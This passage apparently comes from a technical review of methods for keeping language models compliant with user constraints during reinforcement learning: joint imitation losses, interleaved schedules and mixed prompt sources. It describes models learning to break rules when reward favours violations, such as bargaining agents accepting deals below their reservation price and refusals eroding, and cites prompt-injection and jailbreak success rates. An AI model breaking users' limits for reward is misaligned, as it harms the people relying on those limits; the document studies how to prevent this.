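According to the developers, adding the PTX loss substantially improved generalisation across domains. But they report no comparison with the same training without the loss, and they don't give the loss's weight or the number of examples. The finished model scored 89.8% on IFEval, the highest of the seven models they compared, but this can't be credited to the PTX loss because the reinforcement learning also directly rewarded following constraints.

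*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the successor model, gives an objective with a clipped policy-gradient term and a penalty on changes from the previous policy, but no supervised term. Its description of the training method doesn't mention PTX either. Moonshot AI may have dropped the loss, or just not repeated a detail from the earlier report. Either way, Kimi K2 shows that a developer found the method practical at that scale, but it doesn't measure how much the method preserves.

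### CHORD: controlling how much the model imitates

Researchers have measured joint losses more carefully when using them for a different purpose, teaching a model reasoning it would be unlikely to discover by itself. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which uses the weighted sum above with GRPO as the reinforcement learning part and no KL penalty. The examples come from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

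One version, CHORD-µ, changes the weight $\mu$ during training. In the run compared with fixed weights, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and then stays there. The model therefore imitates the chosen examples at first and later learns mostly from its own attempts.

The other version, CHORD-φ, keeps $\mu$ fixed, at 0.1 in the main analysis, and gives each token in an example its own weight:

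$$\phi_t=p_t(1-p_t),\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}).$$

The loss pushes up the score the network gives to the example's token before converting scores to probabilities. In ordinary imitation, the strength of this push is $1-p_t$, so the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the most effect. The extra weight changes the strength to $p_t(1-p_t)^2$.

| Probability the model gives the example's token | Push under ordinary imitation | Push under CHORD-φ |
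| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.148 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Very unlikely tokens now have little effect, which keeps an unfamiliar style from disrupting the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting tokens by their probability $p_t$ alone. This prevented the disruption, but it mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely, and the variety of the model's responses collapsed. The factor $1-p_t$ reduces this effect by giving those tokens less weight.

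The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 5,000 expert solutions and 20,000 reinforcement learning problems. The tool-use experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on 500 expert examples and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks. Scores in the table are percentages. AMC and AIME are maths competitions, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

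| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| One pass of imitation | 42.5 | 8.5 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Best imitation run, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| CHORD-µ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD-φ scored highest on all four tests. It beat GRPO alone by about ten points on AMC but only 1.4 on BFCL. It also beat LUFFY, which puts expert solutions into GRPO's groups as if they were the model's own attempts, and which scored 52.8 on AMC and 76.1 on BFCL. CHORD-µ gained on the maths tests but scored 2.5 points below GRPO alone on MMLU-Pro, the only test in the table outside the training subjects.

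Of these experiments, the fixed-weight runs are the most like an ordinary anchor. Without the token-level weight, fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.5 reduced the reward the model reached. A weight of 0.02 avoided most of that reduction but did not significantly improve on GRPO alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fixed weight keeps pulling the model between two different ways of reasoning. A supervised loss can therefore reduce capability, at least when its examples come from a model that writes very differently from the one being trained.

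Neither remedy suits an anchor particularly well. CHORD-µ reduces the weight because the model is supposed to surpass its teacher, but an anchor has to keep working for as long as the reward favours violations. In the simplified calculation above, a final weight of 0.05 would hold compliance at only 0.3%. CHORD-φ would provide almost no correction when the model most needed it. If reinforcement learning has already reduced the probability of a compliant action to 1%, the table shows that the token-level weight cuts the push towards that action about a hundredfold. CHORD-φ might still help if applied before compliance had fallen far.

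### SRFT: letting uncertainty set the weight

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SRFT*, also combine imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage, but set the imitation weight according to the policy's entropy $H$, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The demonstrations enter the update twice, once through an imitation loss and once as extra attempts in the reinforcement learning groups:

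$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{\mathrm{demo}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}^{\mathrm{demo}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}^{\mathrm{self}},\qquad w\propto e^{-H(\pi_\theta)}.$$

The imitation weight falls when the policy is uncertain and rises when it is confident. The rationale is that supervised training shifts the whole distribution coarsely, while reinforcement learning changes it more selectively.

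The main baselines are "zero-RL" methods, which apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model without a supervised stage. SRFT outperformed them by 9.0% on five maths tests and by 10.9% on three tests outside the training subjects. SRFT trains on demonstrations that the zero-RL methods don't have, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the weighting.

Entropy is also an indirect guide to whether an anchor is needed. Low entropy raises the imitation weight, which could help when a policy has become confident in breaking a rule. But the weight also rises when a policy confidently follows the rule, because entropy is low in both cases.

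CHORD and SRFT mainly test whether demonstrations improve reasoning or tool use, and their main results don't include how often a model respects a user's limits. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it tracks whether tool calls have the required format. With an auxiliary supervised loss, the format reward rose quickly during training and stayed high, and removing the loss lowered performance on the final tests. But since the format was part of the reward, the experiment suggests that examples help a model learn a rule that reinforcement learning also rewards, which is easier than preserving a rule that it doesn't reward.

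### How an anchor can cause forgetting

Training a model to imitate even a small amount of good data can do harm. In the CHORD table, one pass of imitation on 500 DeepSeek-R1 examples lowered the Llama model's tool-use score from 46.2 to 34.0, even though the examples came from a stronger model and covered the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues tracked the effect over time on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy first fell as the expert's style disrupted the model's own, then rose above its starting point as the model adapted, and finally declined as it overfitted.

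The model can also adopt the style of the expert solutions. DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, and the starting model's averaged 659. After training with CHORD-µ, the model's solutions averaged 6,081 tokens, compared with 1,423 after GRPO alone and 2,444 after CHORD-φ. Fu, Gu and colleagues found that compliance with instructions tended to fall as reasoning got longer, so an anchor made of long expert solutions could weaken the instruction-following it was meant to protect, even if every solution were compliant.

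Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general account of why some training causes more forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks (maths, chemistry questions and tool use), using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. They then tested older skills on six benchmarks, including IFEval. Because a model can avoid forgetting by barely learning, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given level of new skill. Reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting when it reached the same performance on the new tasks.

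What best predicted the forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new\ task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2=0.71$). In a small image-classification experiment, where every model could be trained to convergence, it explained 96%.

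The image experiment also helps separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. A small network learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as an 8. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever correct answers it already preferred, while supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice among them and caused more forgetting about clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the network least and trained on those with the ordinary supervised loss. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's results. Imitation therefore need not be harmful if the text is close to what the model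 would have produced anyway.

Another possible explanation for why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does is that it also uses failed attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a method that trains only on the current model's successful attempts. Like GRPO, this method changed the model less than training on fixed external examples did, which suggests that using the model's own text matters more than including failures.

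Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, from experiments on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic as the new tasks. They attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, not to the KL penalty or the way the trainer calculates advantages. They also find that data need only be approximately on-policy to help, which matters for anchors because generating fresh samples at every update takes a lot of compute.

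Both studies use imitation to teach the new task, whereas an anchor adds a smaller imitation loss to preserve old behaviour. Neither study uses a reward that favours breaking rules. Their results suggest which examples will disturb a model least, but not whether training on those examples can counteract such a reward.

### Using the model's own earlier responses

Developers should therefore, where possible, sample the anchor's examples from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The imitation loss, like the pretraining loss in PPO-ptx, acts as a KL penalty towards the source of its text. For responses sampled from the starting model, that penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is zero and has zero gradient when training begins. On average, these examples don't affect the policy until it drifts, and then they pull it back. The loss on examples by another author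 has its minimum elsewhere, so it pulls the model towards that author's style from the first update, even if the model hasn't forgotten anything.

A developer would normally keep only the samples that satisfy the constraint. If the starting model complies a fraction $c$ of the time, the filtered samples have a KL divergence of $\log(1/c)$ from its usual behaviour, the smallest possible for a distribution that always complies. This is 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 80% compliance and 2.3 nats at 10%. If another model wrote the examples instead, and its text diverged by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 400-token response would be 20 nats, most of which may have nothing to do with the constraint.

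Filtering for compliance yields few usable samples if the model almost never complies, so examples written by a person or another model may be the only option. A model's own attempts at good behaviour also aren't always good. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains agents on their own repaired versions of unsafe attempts, with a separate program scoring the repairs. On AgentDojo, a test of whether hostile text can hijack an agent, the attack success rate was 0.621 without that scoring and 0.540 with the full method.

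A developer might also refresh the examples during training by sampling from the current policy. These samples need to be filtered for compliance, because imitating the policy's own unfiltered samples has an average gradient of zero and so leaves its behavior unchanged, including its violations. Filtering can work, but only while the policy still complies often enough to supply examples. Samples saved before training remain available even if compliance falls, though they become outdated as the policy changes.

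Some indirect evidence suggests that similarity helps in a joint loss. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert whose style was closer to that of the Llama model they were training. The methods that relied most on imitation could gain more from the closer expert. But the comparison measured task performance, and neither expert was an earlier version of the Llama model.

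None of these studies tests whether a model's own earlier responses preserve constraint compliance better than responses from another source. A direct test would compare three runs of the same reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a rule increases the reward. One run would also train the model to imitate compliant responses from the starting model, the second would use compliant responses from a different model, and the third would have no anchor. The first two would use the same anchor prompts and weight. Comparing each with the third would show how much compliance its examples preserved and how much they reduced task performance.

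## Alternating supervised training with reinforcement learning

A joint loss puts the imitation gradient and the reward gradient into the same update. A developer can instead give each its own updates and switch between them, a schedule known as *interleaving*. The simplest version repeats two steps until training ends:

1. Run $K$ reinforcement learning updates on task prompts.
2. Run $J$ supervised updates on the chosen examples, starting from the weights that step 1 produced.

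Each phase can have its own learning rate and batch size, and the trainer never needs both kinds of batch in memory at once.

With one update of each kind and a small learning rate $\eta$, interleaving is almost the same as summing the losses. Under plain gradient descent, the two updates together change the weights by

$$-\eta\,(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}})+\eta^2\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+O(\eta^3).$$

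The term in $\eta$ is the step a summed loss would take. The term in $\eta^2$ arises because the trainer computes the supervised gradient after the policy has moved. In longer blocks, the difference from the summed loss builds up, and the policy drifts further on one objective before the other corrects it. The extreme case is a single supervised phase before or after reinforcement learning, where the schedule switches objectives only once.

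The simplified task used above for the joint loss, where the policy either complies or breaks a rule for more reward, shows how much block length can matter. With the joint loss, holding compliance at 90% required a supervised weight of 0.75, three times the weight on the reward. The equivalent when interleaving is three supervised updates for every reinforcement learning update. If one reinforcement learning update can lower the log-odds of complying by at most 0.05, the cycle settles into the following pattern.

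| Reinforcement learning updates per block | Supervised updates per block | Compliance after the reinforcement learning block | Compliance after the supervised block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 89% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 52% | 97% |
| 300 | 900 | 3% | 99% |

The ratio of updates is the same in every row, but the swing in compliance grows from 2 points to 96. A developer who measured compliance only after supervised blocks would think the longest blocks worked best. Shen's 128-update run on mixed tasks showed that real erosion can be fast enough for this to matter.

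### What a single supervised phase leaves behind

Most developers run supervised training first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes bargaining agents that lost a constraint when trained in this order. Supervised training taught them to hold out for good terms. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for profitable deals but not for walking away. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 93–99% of its negotiations, while sellers based on an 8-billion-parameter model accepted less than their reservation price, the minimum they were supposed to take. Accepting such a deal and sensibly walking away both earned zero reward, so the agents had no incentive to choose one over the other. On most measures, the two stages together left the models within two percentage points of their starting scores.

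Lengthening the supervised phase, skipping it, or putting it last can each cause problems. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that models with too much supervised training improved less during reinforcement learning, even though their gradients were larger. In *ACLArena* (2026), agents that went straight to reinforcement learning on search tasks produced fewer validly formatted outputs and ran out of space more often. Putting the supervised phase last protects what the model learned from the examples but leaves the task skill it gained from reinforcement learning unprotected.

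### Why training in sequence can miss a good compromise

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, analyse this problem for supervised training combined with preference learning. Their preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), not online reinforcement learning. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, with no sampling from the policy and no separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_\ell$, it minimises

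$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_\ell\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\ell\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

They judge each method by the combined loss $\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two objectives. They prove that on some datasets, DPO followed by supervised training stays a constant distance above the lowest possible combined loss, for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 and however long both phases run. This happens because the last phase minimises only its own loss, so it moves the model weights past any point that balances the two. The proof shows only that such datasets exist. On other data the gap could be small or absent, for instance if some setting of the model weights minimises both losses.

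The alternating algorithm ALRIGHT uses DPO for each update with probability $\lambda$ and supervised training otherwise. On average, each update is a step on the combined loss, and the expected distance from the minimum shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates.

The adaptive algorithm, MAXRIGHT, works on whichever objective is further behind. It compares

$$\lambda\,(f_{\mathrm{DPO}}-f^*_{\mathrm{DPO}})\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\lambda)\,(f_{\mathrm{SFT}}-f^*_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

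and updates on the larger, where each $f^*$ is the best loss from a separate run on that objective alone. With $\lambda=0.5$, a DPO loss 0.2 above its best and a supervised loss 0.5 above its best, the next update is supervised. Evaluating both losses takes time and memory, so a cheaper version does it only every $k$ updates. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, checking at every update kept the two objectives balanced, while checking every 1,000 updates let them oscillate widely.

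Fernando and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on human preference pairs and on instructions with GPT-4's answers. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a baseline response, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. All scores are percentages.

| Training | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
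| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In sequence | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Summed loss | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

(For training in sequence, the columns correspond to splits of 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3 between supervised training and DPO.)

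Alternation raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points. The MMLU differences were small, and each alternating method scored below sequential training at one of the three settings, although Fernando and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Summing the losses also raised the win rate by 19 to 29 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on both objectives throughout, whether or not the updates alternate.

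Alternation's clearer advantage is its shorter running time. The summed loss took up to 58% longer to run than sequential training, while the alternating methods added little. But each summed update processes two batches, while each alternating update processes only one. The saving would probably also be a smaller share of the total time in online reinforcement learning, where generating the attempts takes much of the time. A summed loss also does not have to hold both batches in memory, since a trainer can compute the two gradients in turn, as InstructGPT's did.

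The convergence guarantee doesn't carry over directly to online reinforcement learning either. The analysis treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, which makes both losses convex, so gradient steps can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A loss based on expected reward isn't convex even in this simple model, and the training data change as the policy changes.

### Does each stage necessarily undo the other?

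In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that whichever method comes second will damage what the first achieved. They offer a theorem for each order.

For supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, they assume that the supervised model matches the distribution of its training data exactly, that both stages use the same distribution of prompts, and that reinforcement learning reaches the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. The supervised loss then rises by

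$$C_1(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\,r(x,y)\right]\ge 0.$$

Niu and colleagues describe the increase as strictly positive but prove only that it isn't negative. Strict positivity follows easily, because $C_1$ is equal to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})$, which is positive whenever the policy changes. But this also shows that the theorem establishes little, because any change to a model that fits its data perfectly, even a good change, makes the fit worse.

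Supervised loss can therefore rise without a loss of compliance. In the API example with $\beta=0.12$, where compliance fell from 90% to 44%, the supervised loss would rise by 0.47 nats. If a policy initially divides its attempts equally between two compliant solutions, and one earns more reward by the same margin, its supervised loss rises by 0.61 nats with the same $\beta$, even though it never breaks the rule.

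Niu and colleagues conclude that supervised training after reinforcement learning must lower the expected reward. They assume that the KL divergence between the policy before and after supervised training lies between two positive bounds. Their proof also requires the reward to fall at least in proportion to that divergence, whichever direction the policy moves. They assert this requirement without deriving it from their other assumptions, and it can be false. The KL penalty stops reinforcement learning short of the highest possible reward, so supervised training on the policy's own highest-scoring responses could raise the reward.

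A weaker result in the same paper is more useful for choosing block lengths. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and a supervised block changes the policy by at most $B$ nats on average, the expected reward can change by no more than $R\sqrt{2B}$. With $R=1$ and $B=0.02$, it can fall by at most 0.2. Short supervised blocks therefore limit the immediate loss of capability.

Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. After two passes of supervised training, GRPO raised the supervised loss above that of the untrained model. When the order was reversed, supervised training lowered the reward that GRPO had achieved, and final accuracy was about 67%, compared with 69% before any training. Two passes over correctly labelled examples of the same task would not normally make a model worse, so the supervised training settings may partly explain the drop.

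The paper recommends treating the two methods as one joint optimisation problem, but its experiment has no interleaved run. Its theory also applies to interleaving, because any policy that differs from the supervised data has a higher supervised loss, whatever schedule produced it. Interleaving can therefore only change the compromise between the two objectives. Niu and colleagues also cite *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, a study of models that process images and text, as finding no synergy between the two methods under two-stage, interleaved or progressive training.

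### Supervised updates on the hardest questions

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) interleaves the two kinds of training for a different reason. GRPO provides no learning signal on questions where every attempt fails, so the paper's method, ReLIFT, collects these questions during GRPO and pairs each with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. Once there are enough to fill a batch, the trainer runs one supervised update on them and returns to GRPO. The supervised loss includes a small entropy bonus so that imitation doesn't narrow the policy too much. Supervised updates are frequent early on, when the model fails often, and become rarer as it improves.

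The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five maths tests and MMLU-Pro.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average response length (tokens) | Hours on eight GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.9 | 2,175 | 40 |
| Supervised training only | 49.0 | 5,533 | 8 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 4,534 | 63.5 |
| Summed loss | 48.6 | 5,508 | 113.5 |
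| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 3,502 | 52 |

The two-stage run in the table used as many worked solutions as ReLIFT, 8,640, so the 1.8-point difference is a reasonable measure of what interleaving added. The comparison with a summed loss is less reliable. Its reported response lengths on all six tests, and three of its six accuracies, are identical to those for supervised training alone, which suggests a copying error.

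Ma and colleagues also tried running a supervised update after every reinforcement learning update, on the same questions. Average accuracy fell to 23.8%, below the untrained model's 31.4%. That run used far more worked solutions than ReLIFT, so the drop may be due to the amount of imitation rather than the frequent switching. With the number of solutions held equal, a run with a supervised update every eight steps reached 49.1%.

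Accuracy also depended on how many questions were collected before each supervised update. On the five maths tests, accuracy after 400 steps was 41.1% with 32 questions, 49.0% with 64, 47.8% with 128 and 45.9% with 256. A larger collection makes supervised updates less frequent but less noisy, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. When Ma and colleagues also included questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, larger collections worked better, so 64 isn't a general recommendation.

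### Freezing weights between phases

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, found that supervised training changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did, and that many of the supervised changes were unnecessary. Randomly discarding half of the weight changes lowered accuracy from 29.3% to 28.4% after supervised training, but from 35.5% to 29.9% after reinforcement learning. They concluded that blocks of supervised training risk overwriting small but important changes from reinforcement learning.

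Their method, MIFO, adds two protections to a schedule like ReLIFT's. The supervised loss covers only the tokens in each solution where the policy's entropy is highest, which usually makes the weight changes smaller. The trainer also records how much each group of weights $j$ moved during the latest reinforcement learning block $i$ and combines this with a running record:

$$\tilde{C}^{\,j}_i=\alpha\,C^{\,j}_{i-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|\theta^{\,j}_{\mathrm{end},i}-\theta^{\,j}_{\mathrm{start},i}\big\|_2.$$

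The method freezes the highest-scoring groups during the next supervised block, then unfreezes them. It keeps the recorded scores of the frozen groups and resets the others to zero.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, interleaving alone averaged 34.0% over the same six tests. Selecting tokens alone raised this to 39.2%, freezing weights alone raised it to 38.4%, and doing both raised it to 40.0%. The two protections seem largely redundant, since either one provides most of the gain. On the 7B model, MIFO scored 54.3%, about the same as SRFT's 54.1%, while using 1.5% of the supervised data and 20.4% of the reinforcement learning data.

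### Scheduling for compliance instead of skill

ReLIFT and MIFO use supervised blocks to add skill, and their main experiments measure reasoning, not whether the model respects a user's limits. To preserve behaviour, their schedules would need to respond to compliance. ReLIFT runs a supervised update when the model fails at the task, so a model that succeeds by breaking a rule never triggers one. The trainer could instead test the policy on separate prompts every few updates, start a supervised block when compliance falls below a set level, and stop once it recovers. The reward would still favour violations, so compliance would fall again after every block.

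MIFO's protections could weaken such an anchor. Suppose reinforcement learning has reduced the probability of a compliant action to 1% and raised that of the violation to 99%. The entropy at that decision is only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 when the two are equally likely, so token selection would probably exclude that token from the supervised loss. Freezing the weights that reinforcement learning changed most could also weaken the anchor, because those may be the weights through which the model learned to break the rule.

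Using freezing to protect compliance would mean reversing the method, so that the weights that matter most to the supervised behaviour stay fixed during reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but their pruning experiment suggests it could substantially reduce performance, since reinforcement learning lost 5.6 points when they removed half of its weight changes at random. The bargaining agents also show that a behaviour can disappear during reinforcement learning even when supervised training came first, so reinforcement learning's small weight changes are not necessarily harmless.

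## Adding preference-graded and safety prompts to the training mix

A developer can add preference-graded and safety prompts to the reinforcement learning mix without the example responses that imitation losses need. The policy generates the responses, a scorer grades them, and the trainer treats them like any other reinforcement learning data. This avoids pulling the model towards another author's style, because all the text comes from the current policy.

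Each source of prompts in the mix has its own reward. A maths problem or coding task keeps its outcome reward. A general question, such as a request for advice, goes to a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. A harmful request goes to a safety model or a simple check for refusal, and a prompt with explicit constraints goes to a program or model that verifies them. If source $k$ supplies a share $s_k$ of the prompts, the objective is

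$$J(\theta)=\sum_k s_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_k(x,y)\big].$$

The practice goes back at least to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), who trained an assistant on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Rewarding only harmlessness could produce a model that refuses everything, while rewarding only helpfulness would encourage a model to answer even harmful requests.

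### Share of prompts and share of influence

A source that supplies 20% of the prompts may have much less than 20% of the influence on the update, because GRPO gets no signal from groups with identical rewards. If the reward is pass or fail and the policy passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts has mixed results is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Suppose 80% of the prompts are tasks that the policy solves half the time, and 20% are harmful requests that it should refuse. With groups of eight, the influence of the safety prompts depends on how often the policy already refuses.

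| Harmful requests refused | Safety groups with mixed results | Safety prompts' share of all groups with mixed results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 15% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 83% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 8% | 1.9% |

The safety prompts have little effect while the policy behaves well and more effect as its behavior worsens, which is useful in an anchor. But they lose their influence again if the policy has almost stopped refusing. An imitation loss, by contrast, pushes hardest towards responses the policy has become unlikely to give.

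Unlike pass/fail grades, preference scores rarely tie. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so eight responses split evenly between 2.00 and 2.02 get the same advantages as four passes and four failures. Preference-graded prompts therefore keep their full influence throughout training, even when the score differences are trivial.

GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so multiplying one source's rewards by ten changes nothing. PPO doesn't do this, so larger rewards can give a source more influence. Response length can also affect a source's influence, as it does with an imitation loss averaged over tokens.

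Many trainers filter out prompts that give no signal, which can remove prompts that are needed as anchors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes dropping maths problems after each pass if the policy solved them every time or never. The team returns 1% of the easy problems to the training set because the policy may otherwise forget how to solve them. Safety prompts that the policy always refuses are easy in the same sense, and without them the trainer could not notice or correct a later loss of refusal on those prompts.

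### Joint training in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek mixed its prompts in the last stage of training R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. This second reinforcement learning stage aimed to improve the model's helpfulness and harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities" (DeepSeek's report, quoted in Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Tax*). Moonshot AI mixed prompts in a similar way in its joint stage for Kimi K2.

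These reports show that developers mix prompts in large training runs, but they don't measure how much the added prompts preserve. R1's safety record is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated attacks succeeded against R1 every time. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the full 671-billion-parameter model on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that grades the reasoning separately from the final answer. R1's final answers passed 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning only 38.0%. Measuring what the last stage contributed would require a second R1, trained the same way but without the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

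### NVIDIA's domain-by-domain alternative

Wang and colleagues instead trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models on one domain at a time. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software repair, using GRPO with no KL penalty throughout. One practical advantage of separating the domains is speed, because a program can check a maths answer much faster than it can run code, and a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check.

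The table shows three models' scores, in percentages, across the first four reinforcement learning stages. The IFEval scores count only responses that satisfy every constraint. The columns for AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, show the 8B thinking model.

| After training on | IFEval, 8B thinking | IFEval, 8B unified | IFEval, 14B thinking | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
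| Supervised examples | 66.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Human preferences | 45.5 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 83.3 | 90.4 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.7 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Programming | 83.1 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 71.0 |

(The unified model can answer with or without visible reasoning, and its IFEval scores are for answers without it.)

The Nemotron models' instruction-following barely declined during the maths and programming stages, even though neither stage rewarded it and nothing tied the policy to a reference model. This is more encouraging than the results of Fu, Gu and colleagues, whose base models became worse at following instructions during maths training. The Nemotron models may have held up better because they had just completed a long stage of instruction training.

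Training on human preferences caused the largest loss, lowering IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points. Preference-graded prompts can damage constraint compliance as well as protect it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference model rewarded qualities that conflicted with strict constraints, and that the training prompts resembled those in IFEval. Scores on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints, rose slightly at the same stage, but they started at only 21 to 24%, so they had less room to fall.

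In early experiments with the instruction stage, a reward based only on rule-checking made responses less appealing to human-preference judges, because a badly written summary could earn full marks for staying under 300 words. For the thinking models, Wang and colleagues therefore added a preference score to the reward for responses that satisfied the constraints. The 8B thinking model still lost 2.8 points on AIME 2025 at this stage, but it gained back more than that in later training.

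Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of training resists forgetting because the policy keeps producing its old behaviour wherever that behaviour still earns reward. They accept that forgetting can occur when two domains have similar prompts and conflicting rewards. Both the IFEval drop and Shen's API task fit that description. Mathematics and programming rewards rarely conflict with a word limit, so the later rows of the table don't show that instruction-following would survive training that rewards violating instructions.

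The results also come from training in sequence, so we can't tell from them whether mixing would have worked better. Wang and colleagues do report that leaving maths prompts in the preference stage, where a preference model graded them, lowered the AIME 2025 score by about two points. A developer who mixes prompts should therefore keep checking the maths answers for correctness.

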